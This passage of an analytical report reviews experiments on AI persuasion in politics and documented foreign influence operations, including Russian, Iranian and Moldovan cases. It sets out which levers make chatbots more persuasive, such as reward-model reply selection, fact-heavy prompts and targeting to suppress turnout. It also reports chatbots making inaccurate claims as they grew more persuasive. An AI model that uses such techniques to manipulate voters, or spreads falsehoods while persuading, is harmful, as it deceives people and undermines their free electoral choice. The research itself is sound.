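The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against treating this as proof that AI can't personalise. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, and said they expected better models or other methods to find an advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from tailoring in two later experiments, one on immigration and one on schools, with about 1,800 people in each. Both general and tailored messages changed opinions, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage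 points between them. However, these experiments also used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. An updated version of *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that personal data had a comparatively small effect in a still larger experiment, with about 77,000 people and 19 AI models.

Recent research on charity appeals suggests that tailoring works better with accurate data about the reader. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the reader raised more in donations than general appeals in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to a different kind of reader did worst in both. Readers who can tell that a message was meant for someone else may find it less relevant than a general one. Foreign operators who buy old or inaccurate data would mistarget messages more often than domestic campaigns.

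### A debate with an opponent who knows something about you

A conversation gives an AI more chances to use what it knows about a person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. Participants reported how much they agreed with the proposition before and after the debate.

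Participants had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side when that opponent was GPT-4 with personal data than when it was a human without it. That is like going from an even chance to about 64%. GPT-4 without the data also raised the odds over the same human baseline, by 22%, but that could be due to chance. Human opponents showed no sign of benefiting from the data.

The original paper also claimed that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without it (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in *Author Correction* (2026) that this value came from a calculation error and should be P = 0.07. The estimate is still large, with 49% higher odds when GPT-4 had the data, but the 95% interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all. GPT-4's win over human debaters doesn't show whether the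 data helped, because GPT-4 differs from them in many other ways.

Even the comparison with humans was inconclusive for topics on which people held strong opinions. Those topics are probably the most similar to a choice between presidential candidates. Participants also argued a randomly assigned side, so many defended a view they did not hold, which voters rarely do.

### Why the studies disagree

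Many of these results conflict because the researchers compared targeting with different things. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a campaign that has three adverts and an electorate split equally between renters and homeowners. It shows the effect of each advert in percentage points, compared with no advert.

| Advert | Renters | Homeowners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | 5 | 1 | 3 |
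| Mortgages | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Food prices | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Suppose a targeted campaign shows renters an advert about rents and homeowners one about mortgages, and moves both groups by 5 percentage points compared with no message. An advert picked at random would move people by 3.5 points on average, so targeting adds 1.5 points to that. Showing everyone the advert about food prices would move them by 4.5 points, so targeting adds only 0.5 points to that. A researcher could truthfully report any of these three differences as the effect of targeting, but only the last one shows what a well-run campaign would gain from it, because such a campaign would otherwise show everyone the food-price advert.

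Without the advert about food prices, the best single advert would move people 3 percentage points and targeting would be 67% more effective than that, close to the 70% that Tappin and colleagues found. So the value of targeting depends on whether any one message appeals to nearly everyone, which may be why it varied so much between the two policies they tested. Such messages seem to be common. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, notes that political adverts consistently have small and uniform effects, and if every advert moved everyone equally, targeting would add nothing. The review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) likewise concludes that targeted messages rarely beat the single most persuasive one.

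Errors in the campaign's data quickly erase the advantage of targeting. A renter recorded as a homeowner sees the wrong advert and moves 1pp instead of 5pp. If the campaign misclassifies one voter in eight, the average effect of targeting falls to 4.5pp, no better than showing everyone the advert about food prices.

The choice of comparison can't fully explain why the results differ, because Tappin and colleagues found that tailoring had an advantage even over the best of many tested adverts, while Hackenburg and Margetts found none over an untested general message. A more likely reason is that Tappin and colleagues' machine-learning model used data on how thousands of people had responded to each advert, whereas GPT-4 relied on a short profile of each person. If so, a record of what has worked on similar people is more useful to an attacker than further details about each voter.

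*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests another reason, which is that researchers personalise in different ways. Some signal that a message is meant for the reader, to get more attention, while others only match its content to the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts instructed GPT-4 not to reveal the information it was given about each reader, so they tested only matched content. A foreign operator would probably have to hide such information too, because people are suspicious of a stranger who mentions their job and their church.

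Pooling the studies doesn't yet settle whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation. As of November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes the evidence as mixed, with large studies finding that tailored messages are little more persuasive than strong general ones.

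### What targeting gives a foreign state

Even if tailoring a message doesn't make it more persuasive, choosing who sees it can change an election result, most clearly when the aim is to keep people from voting. Suppose that the same advert persuades one voter in 200 to stay at home, whoever sees it. If it is shown to 100,000 evenly divided voters, each candidate loses 250 votes and the margin stays the same. If it is shown to 100,000 voters who favour one candidate by nine to one, she loses 450 votes and her opponent loses 50, so the margin moves by 400. Eldar and Hidir (2025), in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, reach a related conclusion with an economic model, in which the best audience for a targeted campaign is groups that favour its opponents.

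Finding such an audience takes little data. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert campaigns online, bought a Facebook advert in the name of an African American group that urged readers to boycott the election. Kim and colleagues report that the agency targeted the advert by selecting interests that Facebook offered to any advertiser, such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "African American history", so it didn't need a voter list or personality profiles.

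Targeting also hides the message from everyone else. A public call for Black voters to boycott the election would have drawn replies from the Clinton campaign and civil rights groups, but they could not answer an advert that never appeared in their feeds. An operator can also tell pensioners that a candidate will cut their pensions and tell younger workers that she will raise their taxes to increase pensions, with little risk that either group will notice the contradiction. If an AI words the message differently for each reader, journalists have no single text to quote and rebut.

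Researchers have the same difficulty, so Kim and colleagues had to rely on volunteers' records of the adverts they saw. But a message is harder to keep secret the more people receive it, because any of them can publish a screenshot.

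## How persuasive AI-written messages and AI conversations are

AI can change people's minds without tailoring its messages to them. Researchers first showed this with short propaganda articles, and have since found that a conversation with an AI is more persuasive than a written message. In text conversations, AI is now more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Its main advantage seems to be that it can make more claims in a few minutes than a person can write or check. But nearly all the evidence comes from people who had agreed to take part in a study.

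### Articles by an early model

In December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT appeared, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested whether AI could replace the people who write covert propaganda (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had linked to Iranian or Russian campaigns. For each article, they gave GPT-3, an early language model, one or two sentences containing the article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate. GPT-3 then wrote three new versions of each article.

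Each of the 8,221 Americans in the study read articles on two of the six topics and said how far they agreed with the main point of all six, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Across the six topics, an average of 24.4% of people agreed with the main point without reading an article on it, compared with 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version. When the researchers excluded two GPT-3 articles that had failed to make the intended point, agreement after reading GPT-3's version rose to 45.6%, and the remaining gap between it and the original propaganda could have been due to chance.

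With better instructions, and counting only the best of three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the originals. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best articles using the same answers they then reported, so some articles will have scored highest by chance.

These effects are much larger than those of election adverts, but the opinions were easier to change. Few Americans have a settled view on Saudi funding for a wall, and readers answered straight after seeing the claim, before anyone could contradict it. Only 38.7% of readers found the original articles trustworthy, fewer than agreed with them.

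Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that AI text can also shift opinions on familiar disputes, including those over a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. For a state, though, the first benefit of AI writing may be greater output. *Generative propaganda* examines a state-backed campaign in which AI tools helped to increase the number and range of articles.

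### Conversations before three elections

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful and factual. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

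*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average US effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of support, and the Massachusetts effect in double digits. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows the difference in the share choosing a candidate between people who talked to that candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the rival's.

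| Election | Candidate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1pp | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2pp | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4pp | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8pp | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5pp | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3pp | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These differences overstate what a single attacker would gain, because they combine the effects of two chatbots pushing in opposite directions. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation better shows one chatbot's effect. The pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share by 2.1pp, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's by 1.4pp. In Canada, the gains were 5.0pp for Mark Carney and 7.2pp for Pierre Poilievre. These figures aren't exact either, because answers can change between two surveys for other reasons.

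The large effect in Massachusetts fits the earlier evidence that people are easier to persuade without a party label to guide them. The elections in Canada and Poland had parties too, so party labels can't explain why the effects there were larger than in the US presidential race. One possible reason is that Americans had already spent years making up their minds about Trump.

In the United States, the chatbots also made supporters of the candidate they argued for say they were more likely to vote, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no significant effect on how likely the other candidate's supporters were to vote, but none of the chatbots was meant to discourage them from voting.

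Some of the chatbots in Canada and Poland were told not to use facts or evidence. For Poilievre, this cut the gain in vote share from 7.2 to 2.5 percentage points. For Carney and both Polish candidates, the researchers found no significant difference in vote choice. But Vargiu and Nai report that when the researchers analysed 27 persuasive strategies, supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success.

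Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though every chatbot had been told to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in the information the models have learned. An operator could therefore spread falsehoods without asking the chatbot for any. The inaccuracies don't seem to have made the chatbots much more persuasive, since the pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one.

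### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes a much larger set of experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model's size, training, instructions and access to personal data to compare how much each mattered.

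| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6pp |
| A later version of the same model (GPT-4o) | 3.5pp |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, open models | 2.3pp |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, commercial models | 0.6pp |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3pp |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6pp |
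| Personal data about the user | 0.4pp |

A model's size had less effect on its persuasiveness than what developers did after its initial training. Among commercial models, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o came out about seven months apart and were probably the same size, yet the newer one was clearly more persuasive. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the training it does after the initial stage, so outsiders can't tell what made the difference.

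The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how persuasive a reply would be, using 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how much people changed their minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 to 9 percentage points. That made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

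A foreign state therefore doesn't need access to the best commercial models, or their developers' permission, but it does need records of conversations that show how much each one changed someone's mind. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run these experiments, doesn't share such transcripts with third parties, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which people share personal experiences without judging each other.

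More persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would shift opinion by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

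The false claims were probably a side effect. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Rand told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A likely explanation is that a model pushed to make many claims runs out of true ones. If so, a chatbot that made only true claims could be nearly as persuasive on any issue where it had enough of them.

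### Against adverts, debaters and fundraisers

In experiments from late 2024 and early 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than video. In August 2025, they raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. However, the chatbots had more time to make their case, since the typical conversation lasted seven turns and contained 614 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted a minute at most.

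A fairer test is to have humans persuade people in the same kind of conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3pp, and AI moved it 4.6pp more. AI's lead was 5.6pp over the best performers from a persuasion tournament and 5.9pp over professional canvassers. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

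The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters made more claims per conversation afterwards, but did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI's lead was 6.0pp before coaching and 4.1pp after it, by a slightly different calculation that used only the AI conversations from the same study.

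Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The platform blocked pasting, so the debaters had to type every reply during the conversation. Human campaigners who can paste in prepared arguments might come closer to the AI's normal performance, but a campaign that relied on them would still need one for every few conversations.

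The team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6p, compared with people who had discussed something unrelated. AI increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The result doesn't show how people would respond if asked to give a sum large enough to matter to them.

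### Many claims, no hidden trigger

The experiment that slowed the AI down also gives the best evidence of how it persuades. The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only 7. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over people.

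Unlike the changes in an adversarial example, a chatbot's claims work because people read and understand them. But participants in these experiments could barely tell accurate partners from inaccurate ones. Whether they thought a partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false (r = 0.05). Like the players in the two-squares experiment, they were reasoning from evidence that someone else had selected.

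The reward model is the closest that any of these studies came to an adversarial attack on political opinions. It learned from measured changes of mind, so it could have discovered any trick that worked, including one that nobody understood. In the open models, where it helped most, the replies it chose contained about one extra claim per conversation. These experiments found no hidden triggers, but the search was weak. The reward model picked from a dozen ordinary replies, whereas an attack on an image classifier repeatedly adjusts nearly 200,000 numbers.

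Other results suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. Chen, Kalla and Le gave chatbots the same instructions to rely on facts and found no overall benefit. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, were much more persuasive, and those in which it argued directly against the user were less persuasive. However, the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, and a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

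Facts also seem to be better at changing opinions than at getting people to act. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2pp, compared with 21.2pp for helping people plan how they would act and 23.7pp for a mixture of every strategy. All eight worked, so an attacker trying to raise turnout wouldn't need to find exactly the right technique, though it would probably do better with a different script from one meant to change opinions.

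### From a paid study to an election

Participants in these studies had agreed to have a conversation and were paid for it. In the experiments with 19 models, people could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven turns on average. This suggests that keeping people in a political conversation is easier than getting them to start one.

The American, Canadian and Polish participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). That could have made them more guarded than voters who meet a chatbot without warning, but it could also have led some to give the answer the researchers seemed to want. In the experiments with debaters, nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI's effect was still detectable months later, which is hard to explain as a wish to please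 the researchers.

Telling people that a machine wrote a message doesn't seem to protect them, according to *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Telling them that the machine is biased may work better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive when trying to correct people's misconceptions about economics if they thought it was politically biased. A rival campaign could use this by exposing who runs a chatbot, so a foreign operator has a strong reason to hide its role.

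People also dislike campaigns that try to persuade them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), respondents in the United States and Britain found persuasive outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. This reaction would discourage a party that needs the same voters at the next election, but it matters less to a covert operator, who can abandon one false identity and create another.

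Rivals can use AI too, which might limit how much either side gains. The two American chatbots had effects of similar size in opposite directions, so if both reached the same voters, much of their effect might cancel out. Lin and colleagues didn't test this, because each participant talked to only one chatbot. Competition would also offer little protection in a race where only one side could afford to contact voters or had thought to use AI.

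The fading of persuasive effects may limit an early operation more than competition does. About a third of the US effect remained after a month. In the experiment with debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9pp to 1.9pp five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. These experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would make up for the loss.

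Campaigns and covert operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. This shows that the method is practical, but not that it wins votes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists candidate choice among the outcomes researchers should still test.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter by dividing the price of a conversation, $2.39 to $3.68, by its lasting effect on support for an immigration policy. The table divides the same prices by the effects on stated vote choice that Lin and colleagues measured.

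| Outcome | Effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Support for an immigration policy, five weeks later | 5pp | $48 to $74 |
| Choosing Poilievre, straight after the conversation | 7.2pp | $33 to $51 |
| Choosing Harris, straight after the conversation | 2.1pp | $112 to $173 |
| Choosing Harris, if a third of the effect lasts | 0.7pp | $337 to $518 |

Winning a vote for Harris with a chatbot just before election day would have cost roughly the $170 per net vote estimated for television adverts. It could have cost half as much if every new Harris voter had switched from Trump, since each switch would have moved the margin by two votes. But the television estimate comes from real elections, while the chatbot figures hold only if voters respond as strongly as people in a paid study. If the effect were half as large outside the study, the cost would double.

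Better models should lower these costs. The chatbots that Chen, Kalla and Le tested in August 2025 moved opinion on the immigration policy about 1.5 times as far as the older ones had. If the lasting effect grew by the same factor, the original estimate would fall from $48–74 to about $32–49.

The number of people a campaign can reach would still limit how many votes it wins. Chen and colleagues estimate that conversations with every active US user of Prolific would win about 5,500 votes. Showing their paid Meta advert to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000, scattered across the country. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes on the researchers' most cautious assumption about adverts, or about 294,000 on their experts' median estimate.

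A foreign state could reach voters more easily if it controlled an assistant they already used. It would then pay only for computing, which comes to about $2.35 per vote, assuming five cents per conversation and the effect measured for Harris. The real cost would be higher, because people who ask an assistant for a recipe haven't agreed to debate the election, and many would notice if it started a debate.

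## What foreign influence operations have achieved, 2016 to 2026

Russia has run influence operations around US elections for a decade, and Iran and China have since done the same, so there is now evidence from real elections as well as from experiments. Investigators have often proved that an operation existed and, less often, estimated how many people saw it. Nobody has shown how many votes any of these operations changed. Each of these findings needs its own evidence, but politicians and journalists tend to treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

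| Finding | Usual evidence | Common sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| An operation existed | Payment records, stolen identities, accounts that act together | Blaming the wrong state, or counting its sympathisers' posts as its own |
| People saw it | View counts, records of feeds, surveys | Bots, repeat views, viewers who can't vote |
| It changed votes | Comparison with similar voters who did not see it | Operators choose their audience, and other news arrives at the same time |

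### Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid staff to pose as Americans online. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russia's role in the 2016 election, reported in 2019 that it had run about 470 Facebook accounts and 3,814 Twitter accounts. It published about 80,000 unpaid posts on Facebook and bought only some 3,500 adverts. In May 2016 two of its Facebook pages, one posing as Texan secessionists and the other as American Muslims, called rival demonstrations at the same time outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and people turned up to both.

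Facebook estimated that 126 million Americans may have had at least one of these posts in their feeds between January 2015 and August 2017. It also told Congress that the posts made up about one in 23,000 items in US feeds. At that rate, someone who scrolled past 100 items a day would have come across one every seven or eight months.

Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 were concentrated in the feeds of a small share of users. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined repeated surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users during 2016 with the posts of the accounts each person followed. The data show which Russian posts could have appeared in a user's feed, but not which ones the user read. One percent of users received 70% of the Russian posts, and strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats and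 independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the number of Russian posts people received and changes in their opinions, their hostility to the other side or their vote. This is good evidence against a large effect on Twitter users. The operation mostly reached people who were going to vote for Trump anyway, and its posts were a small part of what even those people saw.

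A survey of that size can't exclude an effect big enough to matter in a close election. The three deciding states would have needed about 0.3% of their voters to switch. Suppose researchers could choose at random who saw Russian posts, and that seeing them changed a candidate's share of the vote by 0.3 percentage points. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group would be

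2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.003² ≈ 436,000,

where 0.25 is the variance of a two-way vote in an even race. If people's earlier answers predicted three-quarters of the variation in how they voted, about 109,000 per group would do. Eady and colleagues had 1,496 people altogether, and could not choose who saw what.

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2020) found that interacting with the agency's accounts had no substantial effect on any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. Bail and colleagues surveyed 1,239 Democrats and Republicans in October 2017 and again a month later, and checked who had interacted with the accounts. Those who had were mostly frequent Twitter users with a strong interest in politics and like-minded contacts, so they had little room to become more partisan. But the surveys took place a year after the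 2016 election and left out independents, and Bail and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agency influenced the result.

One study, *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (Ruck, Rice and colleagues, 2019), did find a link with public opinion. Each additional 25,000 retweets of the agency's posts in a week preceded a rise of about one point in Trump's polling. The timing suggests influence but doesn't rule out a common cause. A good week for Trump would give his supporters more to retweet, and might show up in the polls a few days later.

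None of these studies covers the leak of Democratic emails, which may have been Russia's most effective work in 2016. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, stole the emails from the Democratic National Committee and from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, and WikiLeaks published them. Most voters learned of the contents through ordinary news coverage, and moderators used them for questions in the last two presidential debates. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argues in *Cyberwar* (2018) that Russian efforts, including the leaks, probably decided the election. The emails were genuine and newsworthy, which gave them an advantage over Facebook posts from fake Texan accounts. But Jamieson infers their effect from the news coverage and from older research on how coverage affects voters. The whole country heard about the emails in the same few weeks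 as the recording of Trump boasting about groping women and the FBI's renewed inquiry into Clinton's own emails, so there is no comparison group of voters who missed only the leak.

### What "no successful interference" means

US intelligence agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election. Matishak (2026) made the finding public in September 2026 in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, relying on several anonymous sources. The agencies had completed the assessment in 2025 but not declassified it. They also concluded that Russia, Iran and China had run influence campaigns. Russia's was the most significant and aimed to help Trump and damage Kamala Harris, while China targeted particular races.

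These conclusions are consistent if "interference" has its narrow official meaning, which excludes persuasion. "Successful" interference would then mean something like altering the voter register or falsifying the count. Without the text, nobody outside government can tell whether the agencies used the word more broadly.

US intelligence agencies have seldom tried to measure effects on opinion. Their public assessment of the 2016 election, issued in January 2017, described Russia's campaign in detail but explicitly made no judgement about its effect on the outcome. The agencies explained that they study the intentions, capabilities and actions of foreign actors, and don't analyse American politics or public opinion. There is good reason for that limit, because a spy agency that investigated why Americans vote as they do would itself look like a threat to free elections.

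Finding no sign of interference is evidence against it only if the search would probably have detected it. A search for a hacked count meets that test, because paper ballots would expose one. Nobody made a similar check on persuasion, so we can't tell from the agencies' silence whether persuasion worked. We can't tell from Trump's victory either, because Russia's preferred candidate can win for reasons unrelated to Russia.

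### What AI has changed in practice

Some of the clearest evidence comes from DCWeekly, a website that presented itself as a Washington news outlet but belonged to a Russian-linked propaganda network. Its operators at first copied articles from real outlets. In September 2023 they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite the articles, and they sometimes left traces of their instructions in the published text. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues found that the site's daily output more than doubled after the switch and covered a wider range of subjects.

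The ordinary articles made the site seem to have a busy newsroom, which lent credibility to a few planted lies, such as a story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid. When Wack and colleagues showed Americans articles from both periods, the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. So AI let the operators publish more without making their articles noticeably less persuasive. But the experiment didn't measure how many voters would have found the site.

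Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, attempted a broader comparison, using posts made on Twitter, now X, during seven hours around a presidential debate in 2016 and another in 2024. Retweets fell from 40% of posts to 0.01%. Posts on the same subject also became much less alike. Their average similarity fell from 0.99 to 0.27, measured as the number of words two posts share divided by the number of distinct words across both, so 1 means identical vocabulary and 0 means no words in common.

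That result could mean that operators had replaced copying with AI writing, but it could also come from the difference between the two datasets. The 1,063 posts from 2016 came from known Russian accounts, while the 132,923 from 2024 were election posts by anyone. Members of the public don't normally repeat one another word for word, and one of the 2024 clusters consisted of posts reporting that Taylor Swift had endorsed Harris.

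Cho and Yoon also found that 91% of the 2016 posts shared a timestamp with another post, compared with 8% of an equally large sample from 2024. But the public file of Russian tweets gives times only to the minute, so posts often match by coincidence. They acknowledge that different teams collected the two sets and that they can't attribute the changes to AI. Their comparison therefore adds little to the evidence from DCWeekly about how state operators work.

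AI companies can see some of the work behind influence operations directly, because operators leave records when they use commercial models. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories by seven imaginary reporters (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The Iranians used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the stories. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles "looked and felt and read authentic". About a dozen real outlets published them.

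In the same account, OpenAI described a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank in Latin America and hire staff who didn't know whom they were working for (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). The operation aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) adds that some of the Russian claims spread widely enough that officials denied them, while the Iranians' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

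An official denial shows that officials noticed a claim, which is more than most operations achieve, but not that the public believed it. The two campaigns are also weak evidence about American elections, because the Russian one was aimed at Latin America and the Iranian one was mainly about the war in Iran and only sometimes about US politics. OpenAI can catch only people who use its models. A state that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with any AI company, so the published cases may overrepresent careless operators.

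AI also seems to have let more groups take part. US officials told Congress before the midterms that a wider variety of actors were running influence campaigns, including Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports. Matishak reports that the officials attributed this to the spread of AI tools. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Drozdiak that the tools could help foreign actors plan operations and choose whom to target. When she wrote in mid-October, it wasn't clear that anyone was yet using them that way on the midterms.

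### Moldova in 2025

Moldova, a country of about 2.4 million people between Romania and Ukraine, has faced far more intense pressure than the United States. Its president, Maia Sandu, wants the country to join the European Union, and Russia opposes this. Before the parliamentary election of September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a Russian-funded network that offered people about $170 a month to post propaganda against Sandu's party. The organisers taught recruits to use ChatGPT but warned them against using too much AI, because their posts had to feel natural.

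The BBC traced at least 90 TikTok accounts to the network, whose videos had drawn more than 23 million views since January. That is nearly ten views for every resident, although some viewers will have watched repeatedly or lived elsewhere. Anthropic later found another part of the effort. According to Drozdiak, the company disabled accounts that had used its AI model, Claude, to produce material for Russian state media, including material that amplified fabricated claims about Sandu.

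The first two findings are therefore unusually well supported in Moldova, but the third remains open. Sandu's party won 50.2% of the vote and kept its majority, and the result stood, unlike the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, which a court annulled. But the party had won 52.8% in 2021, and it lost eight of its 63 seats. Propaganda might account for some of that loss, but so might four years of high energy prices and the war in neighbouring Ukraine.

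In October 2024, a Moldovan referendum on putting EU membership into the constitution passed by fewer than 11,000 votes. Police had said before the vote that a Russian-backed network had paid more than 130,000 people to vote against it or spread propaganda. If one in ten of those people switched from yes to no because of the payments, the margin moved by about 26,000 votes. Buying votes isn't persuasion, but Russia's loss doesn't show that its operation had no effect.

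### Fake celebrities and inflated views

Russia mostly targeted Democrats in the 2026 US midterms. From early September, AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and others urged Americans on X not to vote for the party. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) attributes the clips to a Russian bot network called Matryoshka, citing a project that tracks such accounts. Some clips carried the logos of real news organisations, and some viewers were invited to join a campaign with the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals.

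We can learn very little about voters from the view counts on the fake Russian videos. A clip could collect up to 200,000 views in its first hour, but then the count stopped rising, and almost nobody liked or shared it. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's conclusion that the operators were using "an army of bots" to inflate the figures. High counts may make a clip seem worth watching to real users, or lead the software that ranks posts to promote it. They may also please whoever pays for the operation.

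### The Talarico video

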